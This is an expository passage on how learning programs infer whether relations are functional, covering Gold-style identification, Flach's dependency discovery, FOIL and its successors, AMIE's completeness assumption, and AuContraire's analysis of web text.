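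Being able to generate new, true examples of a relation doesn't settle whether the relation is functional. If there were infinitely many people, a generator could keep giving a new person's main job and never give anyone's second job. All its outputs would be true and new, and together they would look functional even if many people had two jobs.

*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) relaxes the task in another way. The learner makes k guesses at each step, and from some point on, at least one of them must always be right. For the badges, the learner can guess "all numbers" and "all except the lowest unseen number". If the hospital may have skipped up to two numbers, two guesses are no longer enough. In general, k guesses suffice for a countable class exactly when the class splits into k parts that are each identifiable with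 one guess. For such a class, if the examples are drawn at random, the chance that every guess is wrong falls exponentially with the number of examples. For a yes-or-no question such as whether a relation is functional, though, a list of two guesses can include both answers, which makes it always right but uninformative.

Karbasi and co-authors (2025) studied hallucination detection with and without negative examples. In the badge example, suppose that a language model can output every badge number, and a detector must decide whether all of them are real. If the detector sees only real badges, it has to distinguish the complete set from every set with one number missing, and Gold's opponent can make it keep changing its answer forever. With labelled examples, it can answer "no hallucinations" until a number that the model can output arrives with the label "not a badge". Like the functionality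 learner, it changes its answer at most once and ends up right.

Li and colleagues study a weaker kind of negative information. Each observation is a pair of items, exactly one of which belongs to the target, but the learner isn't told which. Every member of the target must appear in some pair. If the target is either the even or the odd numbers, one positive example identifies it, but the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … fit both sets, however many the learner sees. For countable classes whose sets each contain some but not all items, identification from such pairs requires Angluin's condition and a second condition on any two sets where neither contains the other. The two sets must share at least one member and together cover all possible items.

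These pairs are therefore less useful than positive examples when there are no errors, but they can be more useful when there are. Suppose that the hospital skipped exactly one badge number. If a stream of positive examples may contain one false number, a list of all the numbers fits every hypothesis about which one was skipped. But if the hospital skipped 13, every correct pair contains 13 and every false pair lacks it. A learner that counts how many pairs lack each number can identify the skipped one despite any finite number of false pairs.

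A single mistyped employer can also make the functionality learner permanently wrong, because the learner changes its answer only once, from "functional" to "not functional". Given a guarantee that the stream contains at most k false tuples, the learner can wait until k + 1 people appear to have two employers before changing its answer. But it will then never detect a non-functional relation in which only k people have two employers. No other rule can avoid this, because a stream in which k people appear to have two employers could come from a functional relation with k errors or from a non-functional relation with none.

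## How did early relational learning programs infer dependencies from data?

The functionality learner in Gold's model only had to decide about one relation. In a table with ten columns, each column might depend on any combination of the other nine, so there are 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 possible functional dependencies to decide about. In 1990 Flach described a program in Prolog, a logic programming language, that works out which functional dependencies a given table satisfies. He had in mind databases that people fill without a complete data model, the description of what the tables may contain. Flach and Savnik later added cases in which the model is lost or no longer fits the data.

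### Starting with the boldest claim

A table with fewer than two rows satisfies every functional dependency, because a violation takes two rows. Flach's program therefore starts by assuming, for each column A, the most general dependency, ∅→A, which requires A to have the same value in every row. This implies every other dependency with A on the right. For example, if all rows have the same employer, then any two rows with the same person also have the same employer.

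The program then looks for two rows that contradict the dependency. If it finds none, it keeps the dependency. If it finds a pair, it replaces the dependency with narrower ones that have one more column on the left, and tests those in turn. One version of the program receives the rows one at a time and would process the employer table as follows.

| New row | Claim about employers | Claim about people |
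|---|---|---|
| Amara, City Hospital | All rows have the same employer | All rows have the same person |
| Bruno, Harbour Bank | Each person has one employer | Each employer has one employee |
| Chen, City Hospital | Each person has one employer | None |
| Dalia, Oak School | Each person has one employer | None |
| Bruno, Evening College | None | None |

The program concludes that each person has one employer as soon as it reads the second row. It compares Amara with Bruno, finds that they have different employers, and rejects the claim that all employers are the same. It then adopts the next strongest claim that fits the data, which is that the employer depends on the person. It adopts this claim only because it rejected the stronger one, as no pair among the first four rows tests whether the employer depends on the person.

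### Choosing which column to add

The two contradicting rows also determine which columns are worth adding to the left side of the dependency. Flach's example is a table with columns A, B, C and D that contains the rows (a1, b1, c1, d1) and (a1, b1, c2, d2). These rows refute A→C because they have the same value of A but different values of C. Adding B wouldn't help, since they also have the same value of B and so refute AB→C. They differ on D, so the program proposes AD→C.

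Suppose the table also contains (a1, b2, c1, d2). This row and the second one have the same values of A and D but different values of C, so they refute AD→C. They also differ on B, so the program adds B and tries ABD→C. When two rows differ on several columns besides C, the program tries adding each one separately. For example, the rows (a1, b1, c1, d1) and (a1, b2, c2, d2) refute A→C and lead to both AB→C and AD→C. When two rows differ only on C, as Bruno's two rows do on the employer, there is no column to add and the program drops the dependency.

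Each of these repairs excludes the two rows that made it necessary. AD→C applies only to rows with the same value of D, so the first two rows no longer test it. By the time the program reaches ABD→C, no two of the three rows agree on A, B and D, so no pair tests the dependency. The program's final list can therefore include both dependencies that held in hundreds of comparisons and dependencies that it added to resolve a contradiction and never tested.

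### Why new rows can only remove dependencies

Flach proves that a table can only lose functional dependencies as it grows. Any dependency that holds in the larger table must have held in the smaller one, because deleting rows can't create a counterexample.

The employer example is consistent with this. The first row already satisfied the dependency "each person has one employer", but the program didn't list it separately until the second row arrived, because until then "all rows have the same employer" implied it.

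Flach calls this property monotonicity. It saves a lot of work, since the program only has to compare each new row with the earlier ones and never has to reconsider a dependency it has rejected. It also means that, if the rows contain no mistakes, the program can err only by including false dependencies, because every dependency of the complete table is always on its list or follows from it. If someone stops the program early, its last answer is at least as close to the truth as any earlier one, but the program can't determine how many of the dependencies in that answer are false.

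Flach's program starts with the boldest dependencies, meaning those that the fewest tables satisfy, so it in effect follows the subset principle. Its list includes false dependencies, but more data can correct them. Starting with no dependencies would be worse. Further rows never create a dependency, so the program could never learn from them that one exists. It would be stuck in the same way as the learner that guesses that Joe likes all resorts.

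The program also has to store every row. Any single row is compatible with every functional dependency, so the program can't check rows one by one and discard them. The row (Bruno, Evening College) refutes the dependency only if the program still has (Bruno, Harbour Bank). Flach contrasts this with Mitchell's version-space method for learning concepts, which tracks the most general and most specific hypotheses that fit the examples and can discard each example after updating both.

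### Asking the user about missing rows

Multivalued dependencies do not have this one-way property, because two rows can require a third, as in the timetable of computer science and AI lectures. Flach gives a table of four rows that satisfies such a dependency. Adding two rows violates the dependency, because they require two more that are missing, and adding those two satisfies it again.

A program that treats missing rows as false would have to reconsider rejected dependencies whenever a new row arrives. If it treats missing rows as unknown, it can permanently refute a multivalued dependency only once a required row is known to be false. Flach therefore adds negative tuples, which are rows that someone has labelled as false.

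Users rarely supply false rows, so the program constructs rows for the user to judge true or false. Flach demonstrates this with a flight schedule from a database textbook by David Maier, in which each row names a flight, a day and a type of plane that the flight can use on that day. The program starts with three claims, one for each column, that the column varies independently of the other two. Under the claim about planes, for example, every plane type in the table goes with every combination of flight and day that appears there.

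The user enters two rows for flight 106, a 747 on Monday and a 1011 on Thursday. The program asks the first two questions below. The user then enters flight 204, which can use a 707 on Wednesday, and the program asks the other three.

| Question | Answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Can flight 106 use a 747 on Thursday? | Yes | No revision |
| Can flight 106 use a 1011 on Monday? | Yes | No revision |
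| Can flight 106 use a 707 on Monday? | No | Refutes the claim about planes |
| Can flight 204 use a 1011 on Monday? | No | Refutes the claim about flights |
| Can flight 106 use a 1011 on Wednesday? | No | Refutes the claim about days |

After each "no", the program replaces the refuted claim with narrower ones. One is that, for any one flight, the days and the planes vary independently. Flach points out that nothing can contradict the new claims yet, because no other row has flight 204, Wednesday or a 707. The user adds another row, in which flight 204 can also use a 727 on Wednesday. The program asks no further questions, and the user stops.

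One of the final claims is that flights and planes vary independently on any given day. Each day in the table has only one flight, so the session never tested this. The claim would be false if, on Monday, flight 310 could use a 737 and flight 106 could not.

In this session only the answer "no" forces a revision, whereas for a functional dependency only a "yes" would. The session did not track functional dependencies, but the first two rows are consistent with one, that a flight uses only one type of plane on any given day. The first "yes" refutes it, because it means flight 106 can use both a 747 and a 1011 on Thursday. The user knew this from the start but had entered only one of the two planes before the program asked about the other.

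However, the questions take effort to answer. One of Flach's smaller tables has three rows, but their values can be combined into eight possible rows. A full set of answers therefore includes five false rows, although he notes that two of them are superfluous. The method also relies on the user's knowledge. If the user answers "no" because they have forgotten that flight 106 can use a 747 on Thursdays, the program will treat that row as false.

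### Restricting a claim to where it holds

A program can also respond to a contradiction by limiting what a claim applies to. Emde, Habel and Rollinger (1983), in *The Discovery of the Equator or Concept Driven Learning*, describe METAXA, a Prolog program that does this. It has general concepts such as transitivity and conversity, and uses examples to determine which two-place relations have these properties. "Ancestor of" is transitive, since an ancestor of my ancestor is also my ancestor. "Employs" and "works for" are converses, because x employs y exactly when y works for x.

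METAXA records such a discovery as a metafact, a statement about a relation rather than about people or places, and can turn it into an inference rule when one is needed. It also has metarules that connect metafacts, which could state, for example, that the converse of a transitive relation is transitive. If the program has wrongly concluded that a relation is transitive, this metarule will extend the mistake to the converse, even if the program has no examples of the converse.

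The abstract names only transitivity and conversity, so it doesn't make clear whether METAXA could also look for functionality. The difference between functionality and transitivity matters because refuting transitivity, like refuting symmetry, requires knowing that a statement is false.

Each metafact has a support set, the domain in which it is true. When a contradiction appears, METAXA can restructure this set instead of discarding the metafact. Suppose a program has data only on European cities and infers that the more southerly of two cities is always warmer. It then learns that Ushuaia, at the southern tip of Argentina, is colder than Buenos Aires. It can keep the rule for cities north of the equator, a useful boundary it found through the contradiction.

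The same repair would be less convincing for Bruno's evening job. A program could keep "everyone has one employer" for everyone who doesn't work at a bank, or for everyone whose name doesn't begin with B. Because Bruno is the only exception, the data do not favour either restriction. Both also leave only people with one recorded employer, so the narrower claim has no counterexamples only because the program chose the domain to exclude them. Testing it would require more data about the people who remain.

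### Rules that merely hold in the data

FOIL and most other relational learners of the early 1990s looked for rules that separate positive from negative examples. *Clausal Discovery* (De Raedt and Dehaspe, 1997) describes CLAUDIEN, which instead searches unlabelled data for every rule that holds in them. The user limits the search by specifying the form of the rules. With suitable settings, CLAUDIEN can find functional dependencies, multivalued dependencies and many other kinds of rule. This line of work goes back at least to *A Theory of Clausal Discovery* (De Raedt and Bruynooghe, 1993).

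CLAUDIEN makes the closed-world assumption about each observation and accepts a rule if it is true in every observation. De Raedt and Dehaspe, like Reiter, warn that this approach requires complete knowledge. If one bird is black and nobody knows the colour of another, we can't say that all birds are black.

Complete observations can still produce strange rules. In one example, the data describe two gorilla colonies, each with one male and one female. The rules that hold include "every gorilla is male or female" and "no gorilla is both", but also "every female is a gorilla". The last rule holds because the data contain no other animals, and adding a female chimpanzee would make it false.

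A rule can also hold because its condition never occurs. If the only observation is a white swan, then "everything black is a swan" is true, since nothing in the data is black. De Raedt and Dehaspe therefore offer an optional requirement, non-triviality, that a rule's condition be true somewhere in the data.

This requirement would not exclude an untested claim of functionality. The claim's condition is that x works for y and x works for z, and the single row (Amara, City Hospital) satisfies both parts because y and z can be the same employer. A stricter option, injectivity, requires a case in which the condition is true and all the variables have different values. Here that case would be a person with two different employers, which is a counterexample to the claim. So for a relation that isn't empty, the first option accepts every claim of functionality that fits the data, tested or not,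 and injectivity accepts none of them.

A useful filter would accept a dependency only if two different rows have the same values on its left side. In a table with more than two columns, such rows can exist without violating the dependency, as they did for B→C in Flach's small table. This filter can't help in a two-column relation, because two different rows with the same left-side value always violate the dependency.

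### What happens to the dependencies afterwards

An untested dependency can do more or less harm depending on how a program uses it. Flach explains that a program can use dependencies to answer questions about the existing rows. It can also keep them as a second, stricter model beside the original and flag any new row that deviates from the stricter one. If the program treats the dependencies as laws for future rows, it can either hold them as temporary hypotheses that new rows may overturn or add them permanently to the data model.

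Suppose a program has inferred from the first four rows that each person has one employer, and a new row then records Bruno's evening job. If the dependency belongs to a second model, the row enters the database with a flag so that someone can check it. If the dependency is a temporary hypothesis, the row refutes it and the program drops it. But if a designer has added the dependency to the data model as an enforced constraint, the database rejects the row.

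The designer may also reorganise the tables. Flach and Savnik explain that if Y depends on X, a designer can avoid recording the same information repeatedly by storing X and Y in a separate table and removing Y from the original one. In the employer example, this could produce a new table with exactly one row per person. That table would have no place for a second job, so all later entries would agree with the dependency, even though the program inferred it from four rows, none of which tested it.

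## What goes wrong when a program assumes functionality to replace missing negative examples?

Flach's program searched a table for functional dependencies, but several other relational learners of the 1990s assumed from the start that the relation they were learning was functional. They did this because they needed negative examples to avoid overgeneral rules, and users rarely supplied any. If each input has only one output, every true tuple implies that all others with the same input are false. But if an input has two correct outputs and the data list only one, the program will wrongly treat the other as false.

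### How FOIL uses false tuples

FOIL, which appeared in 1990, learns a relation as a set of if-then rules. Its designer, Quinlan, explains it in *Learning First-Order Definitions of Functions* (1996) with addition on the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The relation plus(A, B, C) means that A + B = C. Of the 27 possible tuples, 6 are true, such as (1, 1, 2), and 21 are false, such as (1, 1, 1).

FOIL begins with the most general rule, that plus(A, B, C) holds for all A, B and C. This rule covers the 21 false tuples as well as the 6 true ones, so FOIL adds the condition A = 0, which leaves nine tuples, three of them true. Adding B = C removes the six false ones, and the finished rule is that 0 + B = B. FOIL then sets aside the three true tuples that this rule covers and builds another rule for the other three.

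FOIL chooses conditions by their information gain. If a share s of the tuples that a rule covers are true, learning that one of them is true provides −log₂ s bits of information. That is 2.17 bits for the first rule (6 of 27) and 1.58 bits after adding A = 0 (3 of 9). FOIL multiplies the difference by three, the number of true tuples still covered, which gives a gain of about 1.8 bits. If FOIL had no false tuples, s would be 1 from the start and no condition could have a positive gain, so FOIL would accept the first rule, under which any two numbers add up to every number.

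The false tuples usually come from the closed-world assumption. The user chooses a limited vocabulary and lists every true tuple in it, and FOIL treats all the others as false. In one of Quinlan's examples, append(A, B, C) means that joining list B to the end of list A gives list C. There are 40 lists of up to three items drawn from the numbers 1, 2 and 3, which make 64,000 possible triples. Only 142 are true, so the other 63,858 are negative examples. With lists of up to four items drawn from four elements, there are almost 40 million triples, of which 1,593 are true. Quinlan gave FOIL a random 1% of the false ones because the full set would not have fit in the computer's memory.

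### What a true tuple rules out

If R is functional and R(a, b) is true, then R(a, c) is false for every c other than b. The row (Amara, City Hospital) therefore gives the program negative examples that nobody has labelled, such as (Amara, Harbour Bank).

In the smaller append example, each of the 142 true triples rules out 39 others, which gives 5,538 negative examples. The remaining 58,320 false triples begin with two lists that, when joined, are too long to be in the vocabulary. Functionality doesn't rule these triples out, because no true triple begins with the same two lists.

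Bergadano and Gunetti's *An Interactive System to Learn Functional Logic Programs* describes FILP, a 1993 program that relies on this inference. The user declares which arguments of a relation are inputs and which are outputs, and guarantees that every input has exactly one output. FILP then needs only positive examples, and it asks the user for any that are missing. Given that sorting [3, 2, 1] produces [1, 2, 3], it may ask the user to sort [2, 1], then [1], then the empty list. In their tests, FILP learned eight of ten programs from one initial example each and the user's answers.

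FILP's questions don't check the user's guarantee that the relation is functional. In Flach's flight session, the program asked whether flight 106 could also use a particular second plane, and the user's "yes" revealed another output. FILP asks for the output and expects one answer, so a user who is asked where Bruno works can answer "Harbour Bank" without mentioning the college. If the user does enter both jobs, no program can meet FILP's requirements. A program would have to produce both employers because both are examples, but each would also count as a wrong output because the other is an example.

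Bergadano and Gunetti faced this problem when they used FILP to learn list membership, since a list can have many members. They added a third argument, "yes" or "no", so that each combination of an item and a list has one correct answer. One could do the same for jobs by asking whether a given person works for a given employer. But this change gives up most of the negative examples that assuming functionality provides. The tuple (Bruno, Harbour Bank, yes) rules out (Bruno, Harbour Bank, no) but implies nothing about the college. FILP therefore needed an initial example of each answer to learn membership.

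*Inducing Logic Programs without Explicit Negative Examples* (Zelle, Thompson and colleagues, 1995) describes two programs, IFOIL and CHILLIN, that use a weaker assumption called output completeness. An input may have several outputs, but the training data are assumed to list all of them, so any other output that a rule produces for that input counts as a negative example.

The programs estimate how many of these negative examples a rule covers without ever listing them, since there may be infinitely many. Suppose a rule allows any word as the past tense of "act". IFOIL counts this as u wrong answers, where u is a rough estimate of how many words there are. A better rule requires the past tense to start with "act" and leaves only the ending open. IFOIL represents this answer as a list of four parts, the three letters and the unknown ending. Because one of the four parts is open, it counts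 u^(1/4) wrong answers. With u = 1,000, the first rule covers about 1,000 negative examples and the second about six, so IFOIL ranks the second higher.

Quinlan's FFOIL (1996) returns to assuming full functionality. It starts each rule with the output undetermined and checks the output once a condition has given it a value. While learning addition on 0, 1 and 2, FFOIL never keeps track of more than 6 cases, whereas FOIL starts with 27. The saving is much greater in larger problems. FOIL took 237.5 seconds to learn to compute greatest common divisors, and FFOIL took 1.2 seconds.

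FFOIL also assumes that every input has an output, which the definition of a functional relation used so far does not require. If no other rule applies, a default rule returns the most common output in the training data. The most common employer in the original employer table is City Hospital, so this kind of default rule would list a person without a job as working there.

### Learning the past tense

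Forming the past tense of English verbs became a standard test for these programs. A program sees pairs such as (act, acted) and must then produce the past tense of new verbs. In the main experiments, the training and test verbs came from a set of about 1,390 phonetically spelled verbs.

Zelle and colleagues first show why ordinary negative examples are of little use here. They paired each verb with the past tenses of other verbs in the training set, so (act, arose), for example, was a negative example. The rule "the past tense is the verb plus some ending" then covers most of the true pairs and hardly any false ones, because another verb's past tense rarely begins with "act". But the rule doesn't determine the ending, so it can't produce the past tense of a new verb. Under output completeness the same rule performs badly, because "acting" and "acts" also count as wrong answers.

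The programs were trained on up to 100 verbs and tested on 500 others, and the results were averaged over ten trials. With implicit negative examples, IFOIL produced the correct past tense for 55% of the test verbs after 100 training examples. With explicit negative examples, both IFOIL and FOIL learned almost nothing useful.

FOIL reached 58% on a different version of the task, which had one argument for the ending to remove and another for the ending to add. That version gives the program a hint about how past tenses work. The experiment therefore shows that implicit negative examples can make up for the lack of this hint, but not that they work better than a well-designed set of explicit ones.

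Mooney and Califf, in *Induction of First-Order Decision Lists*, report a problem with the version that names the endings. In one experiment they used only regular verbs, whose past tense adds an ending and removes nothing, so the ending to remove was empty in every true tuple. Under the closed-world assumption, FOIL built its false tuples from values in the true ones. None of the false tuples therefore removed a wrong ending, and FOIL could not learn that the ending to remove should be empty. Mooney and Califf had to add other endings by hand.

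They also found that IFOIL did poorly on the full set of verbs with up to 500 training examples, barely beating earlier neural networks. This was partly due to overfitting, and they conclude that implicit negative examples are not enough by themselves. Their own program, FOIDL, also puts its rules in order, with exceptions before general rules. A typical list changes "eep" to "ept", as in "slept", then "y" to "ied", then adds "d" to verbs ending in "e", and adds "ed" to everything else. With 100 training examples, FOIDL did better than the best earlier system did with 500.

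Quinlan compared FFOIL with FOIL on ten random selections of 500 training verbs and 500 test verbs. FFOIL averaged 88.9% accuracy and FOIL 83.7%, and FFOIL did better in nine of the ten trials. FOIDL reached 89.3% on the same selections. FOIL can return several answers, but Quinlan counted only the first, which he acknowledges put FOIL at a disadvantage. FFOIL also orders its rules and has a default, so implicit negative examples don't explain all of its gain of about five percentage points. Those examples assume that each verb has only one past tense, which is true of most English verbs.

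### Inputs with two correct outputs

Some verbs have two past-tense forms. "Burn" can become "burned" or "burnt", and "learn" and "dream" have similar pairs. Zelle and colleagues state that any set of past-tense examples is output complete if the past form is unique. These verbs have two, so their examples are output complete only if they include both forms.

Suppose the training data list only "burnt" and "learnt" as the past tenses of "burn" and "learn". The rule "add -ed" produces "burned" and "learned", and the program counts both as errors. It may then add an exception that verbs ending in "rn" take a "t". This exception covers two examples, which is the minimum for a rule under FOIDL's standard settings. Unless the data also include a verb such as "turn" or "earn", nothing contradicts the exception, and the program will produce "turnt" and "earnt".

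The test may not reveal the mistake. If the test data also list one form per verb, a program that answers "dreamed" when the data list "dreamt" gets no credit for a correct answer. Accuracy on such a test measures how often the program produces the recorded form. FFOIL and FOIDL also stop at the first answer, so neither could give both past tenses of "burn", however complete the training data were.

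Output completeness can handle several correct outputs for the same input if someone collects them all. Zelle and colleagues did this in a second experiment, in which CHILLIN learned to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. A sentence such as "The girl hit the boy with the ball" has two analyses, because either the girl used the ball or the boy had it. Their data contained 1,475 pairs of a sentence and a correct analysis but only 1,390 different sentences, so the relation is not functional.

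The CHILLIN experiments included all the correct analyses of each sentence selected for training or testing. If pairs of sentences and analyses had been selected at random, one analysis of an ambiguous sentence could have landed in the training set and another in the test set. CHILLIN would then have treated the second analysis as false during training, even though the test required it.

After training on 650 sentences, CHILLIN scored over 97% on new ones. The score for each sentence is the average of the share of the program's analyses that are correct and the share of the correct analyses that it finds. A program that gives one of two correct analyses and no wrong ones therefore scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 75% on that sentence.

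This penalty is mild when few sentences are ambiguous. Suppose that 85 of the 1,390 sentences have two analyses and the rest have one, which matches the total of 1,475 analyses. A program that always gives exactly one correct analysis would average 98.5%, even though it would miss the second analysis every time. CHILLIN's high score is good evidence that it usually finds a correct analysis, but it can't show whether it also finds the second one.

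### A rule that depended on short lists

A program can also go wrong when its negative examples are all correct. In Quinlan's tests, FOIL learned to reverse lists of up to four items. One of its rules was

reverse(A, A) :- append(A, A, C), del(D, E, C).

The symbol ":-" means "if", and del(D, E, C) means that deleting item D from list E leaves list C. Under this rule, a list A is its own reverse if joining A to itself gives C and some list E is one item longer than C.

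For the list [1], C is [1, 1] and E could be [1, 1, 2], so the rule correctly classifies [1] as its own reverse. For [1, 2], C is [1, 2, 1, 2] and E would need five items. The vocabulary contained no such list, so the rule didn't apply, and FOIL found no error. Once longer lists are allowed, E always exists, so the rule classifies every list as its own reverse.

More negative examples of reversal would not have helped. FOIL already had all 115,940 false pairs for this vocabulary of 341 lists, and assuming functionality would have produced the same ones, because each list has one reverse and 340 wrong ones. The false pair that gives [1, 2] as its own reverse should have exposed the rule as wrong, but the rule didn't cover this pair as long as the supporting relations contained only lists of up to four items. The mistake came from treating lists outside the vocabulary as if they didn't exist.

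Quinlan and Cameron-Jones give a simpler example in *Induction of Logic Programs*. They had FOIL learn a definition of lists with at most one item, using a vocabulary of lists with up to three. FOIL defined them as lists that can be joined to themselves. This works in that vocabulary because joining a two-item list to itself gives a four-item list, which the vocabulary doesn't include. When they allowed lists of four items, FOIL's definition instead required that the list could be doubled twice. Each definition fails once the vocabulary includes long enough lists.

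The solution was a special value that means "outside the vocabulary". When joining two lists gives a result that is too long, the data now include a tuple with this value, where previously they had no tuple. FOIL is not allowed to use a condition that would bring the value into a rule. It then finds the correct definition, which covers the empty list and any list with one item. The employer table would need a similar mark to distinguish a person who has no second employer from one whose second employer was not recorded.

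### Languages that a knowledge base doesn't list

Large knowledge bases usually contain only true statements, so programs that learn rules from them also need substitutes for negative examples. In 2013, Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues proposed output completeness for this purpose in *AMIE*, calling it the "partial completeness assumption". Their program, also called AMIE, uses the assumption to score rules.

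The usual score, standard confidence, is the share of a rule's predictions that the data contain. It treats every other prediction as false. AMIE instead uses

confidence = predictions found in the data / predictions whose input has at least one recorded output.

Suppose a rule predicts that people speak the official language of the country they work in. It correctly predicts that ten people who work in Germany speak German. The data list German for the six who grew up there, but only Japanese for the other four, who grew up in Japan and learned German later. Because the data list a language for each of these four, AMIE's score counts the predictions that they speak German as false. The rule scores 6/10, although all ten predictions are true.

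If five more people work in Germany and speak German but have no recorded language, standard confidence falls to 6/15, while AMIE's score stays at 6/10 because it leaves them out. The assumption therefore helps when the data list none of a person's languages, but not when they list only some. Making the data less complete by deleting the four Japanese entries would raise AMIE's score to a perfect 6/6.

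Another rule, that people speak the official language of the country they grew up in, scores 10/10 on the same data. AMIE ranks rules by score, so this one comes first. If the operators fill gaps using only the best rules, they will add first languages but not second languages. Each person who had no recorded language would then have exactly one, which would make speaking a language look more functional than before.

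Galárraga and colleagues argue that the assumption is certainly true for functional relations and usually true for relations with few exceptions. For other relations, they consider it reasonable if the knowledge base comes from a single source, because such a source tends to list either all of an input's outputs or none. The language example would be an exception. They also reverse some relations to make the assumption safer. A director usually makes several films, but most films have one director, so AMIE would replace "directed" with "is directed by" and assume that the data list all of a film's directors.

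Knowledge Vault, a 2014 Google project that combined facts extracted from the web with existing knowledge bases, used the same idea to label its training data, calling it the "local closed-world assumption". It labeled an extracted fact true if the existing data contained it, and false if the data contained only other outputs for the same input and relation. If the data contained no output at all, it left the fact out. In the language example, a web page correctly reporting that one of the four speaks German would become a negative example. A program trained on enough such labels could learn to treat accurate pages about second languages as unreliable.

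Muggleton suggested treating randomly chosen facts as false instead. If the data cover 200 languages, the ten people in the first example form 2,000 possible person-language pairs, of which the data list ten. Only four of the other 1,990 are true, so a random choice among them would be wrongly treated as false about 0.2% of the time. But most random facts are so implausible that they rarely test a rule. Few would show, for example, that a rule wrongly gives people the language of a neighbouring country. Galárraga and colleagues report that AMIE's score identified much more productive rules than either this method or standard confidence.

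The assumption can also give a false rule a high score. Pellissier Tanon, Stepanova and colleagues warn that incomplete data can lead to beliefs such as "all artists have won an award". Suppose that 20 of 100 artists have won an award and the data list every award. The other 80 have no entry under "award", so a score that ignores people without an entry is 20 out of 20. Standard confidence is 20 out of 100, which is correct because the missing entries here do mean that those artists won no award.

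So neither way of reading a missing entry is right for every relation. Pellissier Tanon and colleagues propose scores that use separate information about where the data are complete. If the data recorded that each of the four people from Japan speaks two languages, a program could detect that one language was missing for each person and stop counting their German as an error.

One can also check predictions against information outside the data. Galárraga and colleagues ran AMIE on an older version of a knowledge base and compared its predictions with a newer one. They counted a prediction as wrong if it contradicted a recorded fact, such as a different place of birth, but only for relations that are nearly functional. Where the newer version didn't settle the matter, they checked a sample of 30 predictions against Wikipedia by hand. For the ten people working in Germany, such a check could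 find evidence that the four from Japan speak German too.

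## How reliably can functionality be read off databases and web text?

AMIE assumes that the data list all of an input's outputs. This assumption is safest for functional relations, so a program that relies on it needs information about which relations are functional. Databases and collections of web text rarely include that information, so programs try to infer it from the recorded facts, and they can make two opposite errors.

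An accidental dependency holds in the stored rows but not in the domain they describe. Person→Employer is accidental in the original employer table, because people can have two jobs but the table lists only one employer for each person. Noise causes the opposite error. If a clerk enters Dalia's year of birth as 1985 in one row and 1958 in another, the two rows look like a counterexample, and a program may infer that a person can have two years of birth.

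### Allowing some exceptions

Programs often handle noise by accepting a dependency that fails in only a few rows. A common measure is the g3 error, the smallest share of rows one must delete for the dependency to hold. To find it, a program keeps the rows with the most common output for each input and counts the rest. In *Measuring Approximate Functional Dependencies* (2023), Parciak, Weytjens and colleagues trace the measure to Kivinen and Mannila.

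Suppose a program examines two tables of 110 rows each. The first is a register with two rows for each of 55 people, and typing errors have given two of the people a second year of birth. The second is a random sample of 110 facts from the earlier employer example, in which one person in ten has two jobs. Such a sample contains about one counterexample on average, so suppose this one contains exactly one.

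| Relation | Functional in reality? | g3 error | No exceptions allowed | Up to 2% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | Yes | 2/110 = 1.8% | Rejects it wrongly | Accepts it correctly |
| Works for | No | 1/110 = 0.9% | Rejects it correctly | Accepts it wrongly |

No tolerance gives the right answer for both relations, because the false dependency requires fewer deletions than the true one. In the full set of 1,100 employer facts, the program would have to delete 100 rows, or 9%, so it would correctly reject the dependency at a 2% tolerance. The small sample includes only one of the second jobs, which falls within the tolerance.

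### Why counting fails on web text

*It's a Contradiction—No, it's Not* (Ritter, Downey and colleagues, 2008) describes AuContraire, a program that looks for functional relations to detect contradictory statements. It uses tuples that the program TextRunner extracted from 117 million web pages. Three of the paper's examples show why AuContraire can't just count different outputs.

| Input and relation | Extracted places | Share of the most common |
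|---|---|---|
| Mozart was born in | Salzburg (66), Germany (3), Vienna (1) | 94% |
| John Adams was born in | Braintree (12), Quincy (10), Worcester (8) | 40% |
| Mozart lived in | Vienna (20), Prague (13), Salzburg (5) | 53% |

Each input has three outputs, so a simple count would treat being born somewhere and living somewhere alike. AuContraire instead looks at how often the most common output occurs. If a relation has only one correct output for a name, and a share p of extractions are correct, the chance that k out of n extractions give that output is

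C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k extractions from n. With p = 0.9, about 63 of Mozart's 70 birthplaces should agree, which is close to the actual 66. AuContraire compares this probability with that of the same counts if the relation has several outputs or the name refers to several people. The most common output then usually has a smaller share.

By this test, John Adams seems to have several birthplaces. About 27 of the 30 extractions should agree, but only 12 do, because several people have that name. AuContraire therefore estimates the functionality of relations and the ambiguity of names together. It scores each relation by averaging the evidence from all names, with less weight on names that seem ambiguous. It then scores each name by averaging over relations, with more weight on those that seem functional, and repeats both steps until the scores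 settle. If John Adams also appears to have several years of birth and places of death, the name gets less weight, so its three birthplaces are weaker evidence that "was born in" is not functional.

Ritter and colleagues ran the program on the 1,000 most frequent relations. Of the 20 relations with the highest scores, 15 were functional. They then examined 8,844 pairs of extractions in which one of these 20 relations gave the same name two different outputs. Only 110 pairs, or 1.2%, were genuine contradictions.

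Most of the other pairs only seemed to conflict. In one pair, Mozart died of renal failure and of kidney failure, which are the same thing. Other pairs gave a city and its country, or facts about two people with the same name. Some were probably real counterexamples to functionality, since five of the 20 relations were not functional. But on web text, two different outputs for one name are weak evidence that a relation is not functional.

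AuContraire also tried to identify the genuine contradictions. At its best balance between precision and recall, 48% of the pairs it reported were genuine, and it found 29% of all the genuine ones. Ambiguous names caused 49% of the false alarms, unrecognised part-whole relations (such as Salzburg being in Austria) caused 34%, and unrecognised synonyms caused 14%. Extraction errors caused only 3%, so more accurate extraction would have helped little.

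### What an outside knowledge base adds

Lin and colleagues removed many of these false counterexamples before counting. Their program, LEIBNIZ, starts with tuples from 500 million web pages and keeps those whose outputs appear in Freebase, which then listed over 12 million entities under more than 1,000 types, such as city or country. This removes vague outputs such as "a town" for George Washington's birthplace. LEIBNIZ also removes inputs such as "Clinton" that match several people. It then scores each type of output separately, so that a state of birth never conflicts with a year of birth, and labels a phrase functional if it is functional for most types.

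The lists left too little data to judge 23% of the relations. For these, LEIBNIZ measures how steeply the counts fall from an input's most common output to its less common ones. They usually fall faster for functional relations such as "is headquartered in" than for relations such as "visited". LEIBNIZ compares the pattern across all inputs with the average patterns of known functional and non-functional relations.

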